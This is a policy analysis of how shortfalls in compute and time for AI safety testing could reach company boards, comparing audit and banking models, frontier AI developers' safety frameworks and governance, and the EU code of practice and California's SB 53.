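Auditors have the clearest duty to report a shortfall, but risk staff at banks are the best protected from executives who might object to their findings. If an AI developer copied only the duty, it would be asking its head of safety to criticise the people who set his or her salary.

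### The three lines model

Auditors and bank supervisors organize these roles with the three lines model, which divides people by their relation to a risk. The first line is the staff who run an activity and manage its risks from day to day. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance officers, who monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who examine the work of the other two and report to the board. The Basel Committee expects banks to use this division, and the EU code of practice for advanced AI models assigns similar roles.

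The further a team is from the activity being checked, the more its resources are protected. A lending department negotiates its budget like any other part of the business. A chief risk officer should have sufficient resources and access to the directors. A chief audit executive can also ask the directors to approve the audit budget. A company therefore has to decide which of these jobs its safety team is doing before it decides how much to protect the team's resources.

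Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Research and product teams would manage the risks of what they build, specialist risk and compliance teams would oversee them, and internal audit would check whether the whole system works. He argued that this division would reveal risks nobody was covering, improve risk management, and help the board supervise management.

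His 2023 article on internal audit focuses on the third of these roles. He argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that the risks are hard to assess even when people look for them. An internal audit function could find weak risk management practices and report them to the directors, who would otherwise depend on management's account. Schuett presents internal audit as an established practice that AI developers should adopt before inventing something new, though he doesn't claim it would be enough.

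To apply these ideas to shortfalls, a developer could treat its safety testers as risk specialists and give the head of testing the same access and job protection as a bank's chief risk executive. Or it could leave the testers under management and have internal auditors compare the tests the company promised with the tests it ran.

In the cyber test example, an auditor with the second task would need the approved test plan, the log of attempts and the record of chip time. The auditor could check these without judging how dangerous the model is. Judging whether the original plan was good is much harder, and the Institute of Internal Auditors allows auditors to take on only work for which they have or can acquire the skills. They can hire outside experts or borrow a "guest auditor" from elsewhere in the company. The obvious guest would be someone from the safety team, but that person could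 not properly review a test they had recently worked on.

An audit also takes time, and a model may be on the market before the auditor's report is ready. Giving the head of testing direct access to the board would be faster. The two arrangements complement each other, because the auditor can later check whether the head of testing told the board what it needed to know.

### Where the comparison breaks down

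Schuett's proposals depend on someone being able to tell whether a company's checks are adequate, but AI developers have few agreed standards for how much testing is enough. The EU code's 20 business days is one of the few published numbers, and it reveals little about how well the team used the time. A bank can often express a risk limit as a sum of money and see when a department has exceeded it. Nobody has a comparable number for how many attempts at a cyberattack a model should make before its developer concludes that it can't carry one out.

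This is less damaging than it first appears, because the audit standards don't prescribe how many audits a company needs either. Under those standards, the chief audit executive compares resources with a plan that the board has approved, and can therefore show a gap without proving that the plan was ideal. A safety team could do the same if directors approved its test plan before the company knew how much delay the tests would cause. The plan would need to state the number of attempts, the model version and the time required.

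The method can fail if management proposes a small plan. Directors who approve 50 attempts will later hear that the team completed all 50, and they may never learn that the team had wanted to make 500. The auditors' list of work they would do with more resources partly solves this, because it shows the board the other 450 attempts when it approves the plan. An outside expert could tell the directors whether those attempts were likely to matter.

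Audit-style rules fit research badly because a team looking for ways to control AI systems that don't yet exist can't say how many chips it needs to succeed, just as a company can't say how much money will cure a disease. Superalignment was mostly in this position, so such a rule would have helped it document the refusals but not prove that 20 percent was the right amount.

Safety staff also often build the safeguards they check. A researcher may train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack and then test whether the refusals hold. Auditors try hard to avoid this. Under the audit standards, if a chief audit executive temporarily runs another activity, an independent third party must provide assurance on it during that time and for the following 12 months. European data protection law has a similar rule. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a data protection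 officer has a conflict of interest if another part of their job involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data.

The overlap affects how a board should read a request for resources. Engineers who want more chips to improve a safeguard are asking for a larger development budget, and they may honestly overrate their own project. Testers who can't finish an assigned check are reporting that the company lacks information. If one team does both jobs under one budget, the directors can't tell which kind of request they have received, and management can cut the testing without changing the team's total budget.

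Complete separation would also have drawbacks. Few people know enough about a new model to test it well, and many of them helped make it. A small developer might find that dividing its safety staff leaves both groups too weak. Banking rules are more flexible than auditing rules, because a bank's risk unit both designs the bank's risk framework and monitors whether others follow it. A developer could apply the banking standard to most safety staff, give testing its own budget line, and bring in an outsider to review any safeguard whose builders also tested it.

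The hardest difference to deal with is that more chips for safety at an AI developer mean fewer for customers or for the next model, as Gan's model of compute shows. Auditing is a minor expense for a bank, which can hire ten more auditors without taking anything noticeable from its traders. Directors who approve a large compute budget for safety are helping to decide how fast the company develops its products, and many will want to leave that to the chief executive. They might be more willing to guarantee the compute for promised tests, which the company can estimate in advance, and let research compete for the rest.

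## How could a shortfall reach the board at today's AI developers?

A head of internal audit who is short of staff must tell the board which checks will not happen. Safety teams at AI developers work under looser rules, most of which the companies wrote for themselves. Suppose the release is nine days away, and the cyber team asked for two weeks of chip time but got three days. It can make only about 100 of its 500 planned attempts.

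At each step between the safety team and the board, the team may have a right to pass the problem on, someone else may have a duty to do so, or one person may be free to decide whether it goes further. A duty helps most when the team has no influential allies, because discretion tends to favour people who already have influence, as Sutskever apparently did at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's officer for resources

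Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for overseeing the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". That duty covers shortfalls, so the team should probably report them to the officer first.

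The policy lets the officer oversee how resources are allocated, but it gives the officer no chips to assign and no authority to take them from another executive. The officer may therefore have to persuade the same people who turned the team down. But the officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, and can withhold approval until the team finishes its test. An executive who wants to release on time then has a reason to find the chips. The officer doesn't have to use this leverage or rule by any deadline, and the team has no right to a ruling.

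The duty also covers only the resources needed to carry out the policy, which causes a problem for the cyber team. The policy sets thresholds for four dangers: help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research. It sets none for cyberattacks. Anthropic does test every model for abilities that could help attackers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), which relies on the company's prospectus for its account of the process. The officer could therefore agree that the cyber test is much too small and still maintain that the policy has all the resources it requires.

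A team testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons would be in only a slightly better position. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that a model is dangerous and to report the results of its evaluations, but it doesn't commit to a number of attempts, a length of time or an amount of compute.

Until October 2024, the policy did give a figure for compute. Its testing method included using 1 percent for elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Anthropic replaced this and other specifics with a general requirement to match the effort a real adversary might make, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. That objection is fair, since a better technique may need far less compute. But a team that receives half a percent when the policy mentions 1 percent can easily prove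 the shortfall, whereas people can disagree about whether it received enough for "significant effort".

In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also describes how it fell short under the first version. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and count its best attempt. The company considered the risk low, and an internal report on the model's capabilities had disclosed the gaps. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. So testers can record a limitation in an official document, and management can respond to a lack of time by extending the deadline.

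### Turning a need into a public goal

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for its work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, and the public gets a redacted version. The company calls the Roadmap a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and resource. Such work can require sacrifices from several departments and conflict with immediate commercial priorities, as in the dispute over the three days.

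The cyber team could ask management to add a Roadmap goal of completing 500 attempts on each new model before release. Management can accept or refuse. If it accepts, Anthropic must report whether it met the goal, and its regular Risk Reports must cover any goals it missed. The directors would then learn, without anyone having to complain, that the team had made only 100 attempts.

The company doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments and may change them. It promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because the company can't reach it. Management could still argue that 100 well-chosen attempts now reveal as much as 500 did a year ago. That might be true, but the directors would need to hear it from someone other than the executive who controls the chips.

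The policy does commit the company to "resource and complete" several unconventional security projects, which it calls moonshots. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched them and had replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way. Such goals get work started, but a company can launch a project with too few people. Directors who want to detect a shortfall would also have to ask how many people the project needs and how many it has.

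The Roadmap is better suited to a shortage that recurs with every model, because the team can use one failed test to argue for a goal that covers the next test. It can't help with a release that is nine days away.

### Dissent in the Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Its experts draft the report, then ask colleagues for criticism, including weaknesses in method and places that need more evidence. In response, the cyber team could write that it made 100 of 500 planned attempts, that the result can't support the report's conclusion, and that it asked for eleven more days.

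The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. This is the policy's strongest provision for a team with a shortfall, because the chief executive must forward the team's objection even if he was the one who refused the chips.

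The policy doesn't specify whether directors receive every comment in full or only a summary, and a summary could turn the team's "we made a fifth of the attempts" into "some reviewers suggested further testing". The drafters may also use feedback to improve the report, so the sentence about the missing attempts might move into the report itself, where directors are more likely to read it. In either case, the comment is more likely to reach directors intact if it is short enough to quote whole.

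Timing is a bigger weakness. The directors receive the feedback after management has decided, and Risk Reports don't accompany each new model. If Anthropic published one shortly before the nine-day period began, the next might not come for almost six months. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, but the rule on forwarding feedback covers only Risk Reports.

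The board and the trust have more power when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its competitors. Management might argue, for instance, that a new model adds little danger because rival models can already do much the same. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Either could then withhold approval until the team has completed its test. But "major" is open to interpretation, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains such approvals before it proceeds, and how it would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

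Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, but the trust must approve them. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, comment on whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They don't audit budgets, but an experienced reviewer who learns that testers made only 100 attempts will probably ask why they didn't make more.

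Shortfalls in safeguards are easier to report than shortfalls in testing. If a Risk Report describes a protective measure, Anthropic must keep to that description or track noteworthy departures and report them, usually in the next report. Suppose a report states that 40 people review suspicious conversations with a model, and management moves 25 of them to another project. The remaining 15 can point out that the published description is no longer accurate. The cyber team can do this only if Anthropic has described the team's test as part of a protective measure.

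### Questions and formal reports

Staff at Anthropic can also report, openly or anonymously, that the company may be breaking its own policy. The recipients they can choose from include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the staff member from retaliation.

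Anthropic revised the detailed rules in February 2026 and published them in March. The revision added an informal way for employees to ask about a possible violation without reporting one. This would be a sensible start for the cyber team. They could ask "would it breach the policy to release on 100 attempts?" without accusing anyone, and might get an answer the same day.

An informal question may also end in a reassuring conversation and never reach the board. Anthropic must update the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate, but that duty doesn't extend to informal questions. The team loses some goodwill by filing a formal report, but the quarterly update must then include the report even if the investigator rejects the team's argument.

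The board hears sooner only if the company determines that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The company must then notify the directors promptly, and it may also tell the public. A report about an unfinished test may not meet this standard, because the team is reporting that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, and an investigator might conclude that the team hasn't shown a material risk. A company could close this gap by treating a missing result as a material risk whenever the complete test could have stopped the release.

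A more basic gap is that a shortfall may not break any commitment. The cyber team's complaint, for example, concerns a test for which the policy sets no threshold. AIWI, an organisation that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, notes that the reporting policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other policies cover breaches of the law and other misconduct. Refusing to supply chips is usually neither illegal nor misconduct, so the team may have to rely on the Risk Report or ordinary management channels.

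The officer who oversees resources also receives complaints that the policy isn't working, interprets its terms and approves releases. A complaint about an underfunded test may therefore amount to a complaint that this officer failed to secure the funds. Staff can avoid this conflict by reporting to the other executive. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

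The rule about the officer's conduct gives staff the right to go directly to a director, but only if they accuse a colleague. That accusation would be unfair if the officer had pushed for the chips but was refused. The policy also doesn't specify which director receives the report. In October 2026 the company's directors included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei.

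The cyber team would gain little from anonymity, since anyone who read a complaint about eleven missing days of chip time would know which team wrote it. Anonymous reports protect people better when many employees know about the problem. Anthropic now shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance, so someone outside the team could notice that the number of attempts looks small and report it.

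About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the board received its quarterly updates and the feedback on each Risk Report. But the review doesn't assess substantive outcomes, so the company could pass even if its testers were short of chips, as long as it had forwarded their objections.

### Anthropic's board and trust

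Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 before its public share offering, describes the board that would receive a shortfall report. According to Sharma, the board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust elected both of them, so neither was chosen by the founders.

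A committee of two outside directors is a promising audience for a team whose request management has refused, but Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't give the team or the Responsible Scaling Officer direct access to the committee. A bank's chief risk executive can take a serious enough disagreement to the directors, while Anthropic's officer would need an invitation, a sympathetic director or a rule from outside the policy. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, also helps run the company, so a safety lead who wants to speak to someone outside management might do better with Reed Hastings, the lead independent director.

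If the dispute came to a vote of the full board, the outcome might depend on a vacant seat. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so a chief executive who had refused the chips could have cast the deciding vote on his own refusal. The company planned to adopt a new charter with its public offering, but under almost any rules the trust would weaken its majority by leaving a seat empty.

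Since April, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly on model training, evaluations, protective measures and risk analyses, so the trust should hear about testing more often than it would through the Risk Reports alone. The policy sets no interval for these briefings and doesn't list staff or compute among their subjects. Management probably prepares them, too. At each briefing, a trustee who wants to find shortfalls should ask testers as well as executives which planned tests the company reduced or dropped.

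The trust can also remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees could dismiss the chief executive only through the directors they choose. Under the scaling policy, the trust can stop only those decisions for which it has to approve the Risk Report, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports more broadly that it can stop company decisions. In other cases the trustees can advise, ask for an outside review or replace directors, but none of these would give the cyber team more chips within nine days.

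The trustees' backgrounds matter because trustees have to recognise a bad test when they hear about one. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert and, since October, an experimental physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That criticism may be too harsh for this particular problem, because a physicist knows how cutting a sample by four fifths affects a result. It applies more strongly to disputes over which research might make future models safe.

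Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. The founders include the two most senior executives. If they supported refusing chips to the safety team, the trustees would have to decide how hard to press people who might be able to overrule them.

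Ordinary shareholders have little chance of making the trust act. Sharma reports that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake until the litigation ends. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce it separately. The trustees can also comment publicly. Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report ends with commentary from the trustees, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. If the trustees wrote there that testing was underfunded, it would embarrass the company.

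### OpenAI's advisory group and committee

The same unfinished test would have a clearer status at OpenAI. The April 2025 edition of the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracked cybersecurity as one of its main risk areas. It also made the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for resourcing the framework's implementation.

This is better for the team than a duty to oversee, because the person responsible can reallocate the chips. It is worse if that person refuses, because the same executive also decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk, so nobody else in management can withhold approval. Anthropic at least requires two people to approve a Risk Report, though the policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree.

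The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from different parts of OpenAI, sits between the testers and the chief executive. It reviews the evidence about a model's abilities and the safeguards against misuse, and makes a recommendation. If the evidence is too thin, the group can recommend deeper research before it reaches a view. The cyber team should therefore put the 100 attempts at the top of its report, so that the group doesn't mistake them for a finished test. The group can still decide not to ask for more research, and the chief executive doesn't have to follow its advice.

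Employees could also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. Testers can use the summary to check how their work was reported. If it describes the cyber evaluation as complete, they know that the qualification about missing attempts was dropped as the results were passed up, and they still have time to correct the error.

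OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and can review decisions and require reports from executives. When OpenAI changed its legal structure in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that kept the committee inside the nonprofit parent. The committee can require protective measures as well as halt a release, so it could order OpenAI to delay the release until the cyber team has made its 500 attempts, and leave management to find the chips.

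The memorandum gave the committee's chair, at the time the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a seat on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information its directors receive about safety decisions. Observers can't vote, but the committee can halt a release by itself. The chair can also compare what executives tell the company's directors with what they tell the nonprofit.

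OpenAI's committee is entitled only to information it requests. At Anthropic, management must forward internal criticism of a Risk Report even if no director asks for it. OpenAI's committee has far more power over a release, but it would benefit from a similar rule, such as a requirement that management send it a standing list of reduced or cancelled tests.

OpenAI's speak-up channel may suit reports of a shortfall better than Anthropic's. The company published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, and under the 2025 framework employees could use it to question how OpenAI was implementing the framework as well as to report violations. A tester could therefore complain that the cyber evaluation had too little compute without first proving that OpenAI had broken a promise. Whoever received the complaint would still have to pass it to the committee, and if the release were nine days away, they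 would have to do so quickly for it to matter.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also supervise a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud company. A dispute over one test would compete with all of that for their attention. The lab's own framework relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 edition, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, meaning that a test suggested it was approaching a dangerous ability. The council would also periodically review how the framework was working.

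If the alert threshold depends on the cyber team seeing a model succeed, a shortage of compute can prevent the review at which someone might have noticed the shortage. A model that succeeds in an average of one attempt out of 200 has about an 8 percent chance of failing every time in a test of 500 attempts, but a 61 percent chance in a test of 100. The periodic review is a better opportunity to notice the shortage, provided the council sees how many attempts the testers planned.

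Meta's framework of February 2025 left the decisive judgement about a model's risk to senior decision-makers. A safety team would have to find out who those people were and whether any of them reported to the board on unfinished tests. Meta's directors are also in a weaker position than most because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace them. They can still ask questions and record their objections, but a team would be unwise to count on them to overrule him.

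In its August 2025 framework, xAI stated that employees had whistleblower protections if they raised concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The cyber team could hardly claim an imminent threat, since it would not yet know what the model could do. xAI's plan to assign named "risk owners" to particular risks was more useful for reporting a shortfall. A risk owner for cyberattacks would be an obvious person to ask for more compute, though the title alone would not give that person a budget or access to directors.

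### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI developers let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so on its own. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company still intends to bring in the evaluators, but would slow development only together with the rest of the industry.

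Such evaluators could notice a shortfall that the directors miss. Someone who sits near the cyber team for a month will hear about the three days in conversation. But an outsider with access to the model and its test results may still not have the records needed to confirm the shortfall, such as the test plan and the record of who used the chips. Without these, an evaluator who sees 100 attempts can't tell whether the team chose that number or had to accept it. The agreement with the company should therefore give evaluators a right to see test plans, resource requests and the answers to them.

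Who evaluators report to matters as much as what they can access. An evaluator who reports to the head of safety can support that person's request, but can't take it past the executive who refused it. An evaluator who reports to the board's safety committee can tell the directors directly, as a bank's internal auditor can, and one who may also publish has another option if the directors don't act. A promise to admit evaluators doesn't by itself grant any of this, and a company could keep that promise while limiting them to questions about the model.

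Embedded evaluators also have a reason to play down a shortfall if management controls their pay and contract renewal. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of Risk Reports are a partial model. They exclude people with a financial interest in the company and require the trust to approve the choice of reviewer. Applying the same conditions to embedded evaluators would give them some of the protection from management that the safety team lacks.

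| Developer | Who could hear of the shortfall | How often | With what power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Whenever staff raise it | Oversees resources and can withhold approval of a release |
| Anthropic | Board | Quarterly, if staff file a noncompliance report; every three to six months through feedback on Risk Reports | Can instruct management; must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals |
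| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | With each Risk Report, and at briefings with no fixed interval | Elects most directors, can request outside review, and shares the board's power of approval |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | When it reviews a model | Recommends further research or safeguards |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | When it asks, or when its chair observes a board meeting | Can halt a release |
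| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Internal councils | When a test raises an alert, and at periodic reviews | Approve the company's response |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Senior decision-makers | When they assess a model's risk | Decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Risk owners; government agencies for imminent threats | Whenever staff raise it | Risk owners work to reduce the risk; agencies depend on their legal powers |

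## What do laws and official codes require?

A company can change its own reporting rules. Laws and official codes are harder to change, but few mention a safety team's resources. None of the main ones in Europe or the United States expressly requires management to tell the board when a safety team has too few resources to do its work. Some come close, though the cyber team that had three days of chip time and made 100 of its 500 attempts would do better under some laws and codes than under others.

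| Rule | Whom it binds | Must the team's shortfall reach the board? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Probably, because leaders must oversee resources, but nobody has a duty to report |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Within about three months, if an employee reports it as a breach of the law or a grave danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | No |
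| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers, from January 2027 | Much as in California, and yearly audits may reveal it from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | Probably, because a board committee receives the safety teams' reports |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Directors of Delaware companies | Directors must try to set up a system that would tell them |

### Europe's duty to oversee resources

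The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify how to organise this work, but the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way. Of the rules in the table, only the code's Safety and Security chapter lists the kinds of resources that people working on risk should have.

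Measure 8.1 of the chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their management of those risks and carries out assessments. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole system. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives that body assurance, meaning an opinion on whether the system is adequate.

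A company may divide the roles differently if that suits its structure, but one that follows this pattern can presume that it meets the measure. Under the pattern, the monitoring executive can't also be in charge of research or products. In July 2026, OpenAI decided to put research and safety under one vice president. If she holds the monitoring role, this would depart from the pattern. That alone wouldn't breach the code, but OpenAI would have to justify it some other way.

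Measure 8.2 requires companies to ensure that their "management bodies oversee the allocation of resources" to the people in these roles, and that the resources are appropriate to the risks. It lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Time isn't on the list, but the list is only a minimum.

Whether the directors must hear about the three days depends on the meaning of "management body". The code uses the term for both executives and directors, so a company could argue that its executives oversee the allocation and its directors need not. That argument is weak if the executive who oversees the chips is also the one who refused them. The chapter also requires readers to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce severe risks, and directors can hardly oversee resources if nobody tells them about shortages. But the measure sets no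 deadline and doesn't say who must report, so a board could approve the safety budget every January without learning what happened to one test in June.

The code's rules on testing may help the cyber team more. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks, including cyberattacks. The test therefore falls under the code even if a company's own policy, like Anthropic's, sets no threshold for cyberattacks. The code also calls for rigorous evaluations, and its glossary lists "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show rigour. If the team chose 500 attempts because fewer could easily miss a rare success, the company will struggle to argue that 100 attempts are rigorous.

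Companies must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A refusal that removes four fifths of a test seems to be one of those decisions.

Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of its signs. In a company with such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about severe risks, and the people who assess those risks are independent enough to reach unbiased conclusions. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. The company acts on internal reports and doesn't retaliate against people who take evidence of severe risks to the authorities.

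These are only examples, so a company can lack one of them and still follow the code. The example about retaliation doesn't mention going to the board, so a tester who emails a director can take little reassurance from it. The survey may be more useful, because a director could ask the company to add a question about whether staff have what they need for their assigned work.

The AI Act is binding even on companies that don't sign the voluntary code. CSET explains that a company that signs and follows the code gains a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it complies with the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance in their own way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. Meta must still assess severe risks, but it hasn't promised that anyone will oversee the resources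 for doing so.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers for breaking the Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for these models don't mention boards or chips, so an official who found out about the three days would have to show that they made the risk assessment inadequate.

### California's reporting channel

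*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer is one that has used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. If a developer doesn't comply with its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report that their company has broken its published safety promises, but it doesn't require anyone to oversee a safety team's resources.

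*California § 1107.1* (2025), which SB 53 added to the Labor Code, creates the route for reporting to the board. It is mainly for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death after a developer loses control of its model. The cyber team's testers would very probably qualify.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. To use it, an employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities present "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

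LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this quarterly sharing the channel's most important feature. Its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the sharing gives directors an accurate view of employees' concerns and lets them check how well the channel works. Directors see management's answer next to the complaint, so an executive who replies that the team "has adequate resources" has to expect questions about what that means.

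The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. A tester who writes only that the team got three days instead of fourteen accuses nobody, so the executive who refused the chips may read the report along with everyone else. The exception applies if the tester writes that this executive falsely recorded the test as finished.

### One shortfall that counts and one that may not

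Suppose a company's framework promises 500 attempts on every new model, but the company releases a model after only 100. The company has broken SB 53 by failing to comply with its framework. A tester can report this through the anonymous channel without showing that the model is dangerous, and the directors must receive the report within the quarter. California's general whistleblowing law also protects employees outside the safety team who report the breach, because it covers anyone who reports a violation of law. If the company also announces that it completed the evaluation, it may break SB 53 again by making a misleading statement about its compliance.

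If the framework promises only to "evaluate" the model, the company could argue that 100 attempts might be enough. It could also argue that the law doesn't cover the promise. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and a cyberattack counts as such a risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A promise to test whether a model can help human hackers might not qualify, even if it appears in the same document. The cyber team's case is stronger because its test has the model attempt long tasks by itself.

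Suppose a research group has half the chips it needs to develop a new way of detecting deception in models, and its project will finish a year late. The company hasn't promised to finish the project, so it has broken no rule. The researchers can use the channel only if they believe the delay presents a specific and substantial danger. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

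The researchers may be right that the delay makes a disaster more likely, but they would struggle to identify the incident. LawAI worries that even employees with better evidence will stay silent because they can't work out whether a new and uncertain risk meets the threshold.

A company can make shortfalls in safety research reportable as violations by putting the research in its framework. If OpenAI had written its 20 percent pledge into a framework under today's law, with a yearly minimum and a named recipient, the Superalignment team could have reported a missed chip allocation as a violation, and done so anonymously. A safety team that helps draft its company's framework should probably focus on these details, although management will have good reason to resist them.

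### What critics of SB 53 object to

Critics disagree about how many employees the law covers. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) considers the definition of a covered employee quite narrow, while LawAI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. The difference matters little to the cyber team, but more to an engineer who schedules the company's chips and notices that the team's share has disappeared. That engineer is protected when reporting a breach of the law, but perhaps not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

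Protection from retaliation is also harder to get than access to the channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to file an internal report, but must have "reasonable cause" for that belief to sue under this section if the company retaliates. A tester might sincerely believe that 100 attempts violate the framework, report it, and lose her job, only for a court to find her reading of the framework unreasonable. LawAI adds that the law doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report.

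The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for a breach of the whistleblower protections, which is a trivial sum for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the company to stop punishing the employee while the case continues.

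SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover outside evaluators. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that legislators removed protections for evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute. A company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the company's board or a regulator. Koch founded AIWI, so he has an interest in broader protection, but an outside tester who got two days instead of ten may be the only person who knows about the shortfall and has no career at the company to protect.

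The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify. A team that is merely short of chips might still have trouble showing that the shortage is such a vulnerability or violation.

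### What New York and Illinois add

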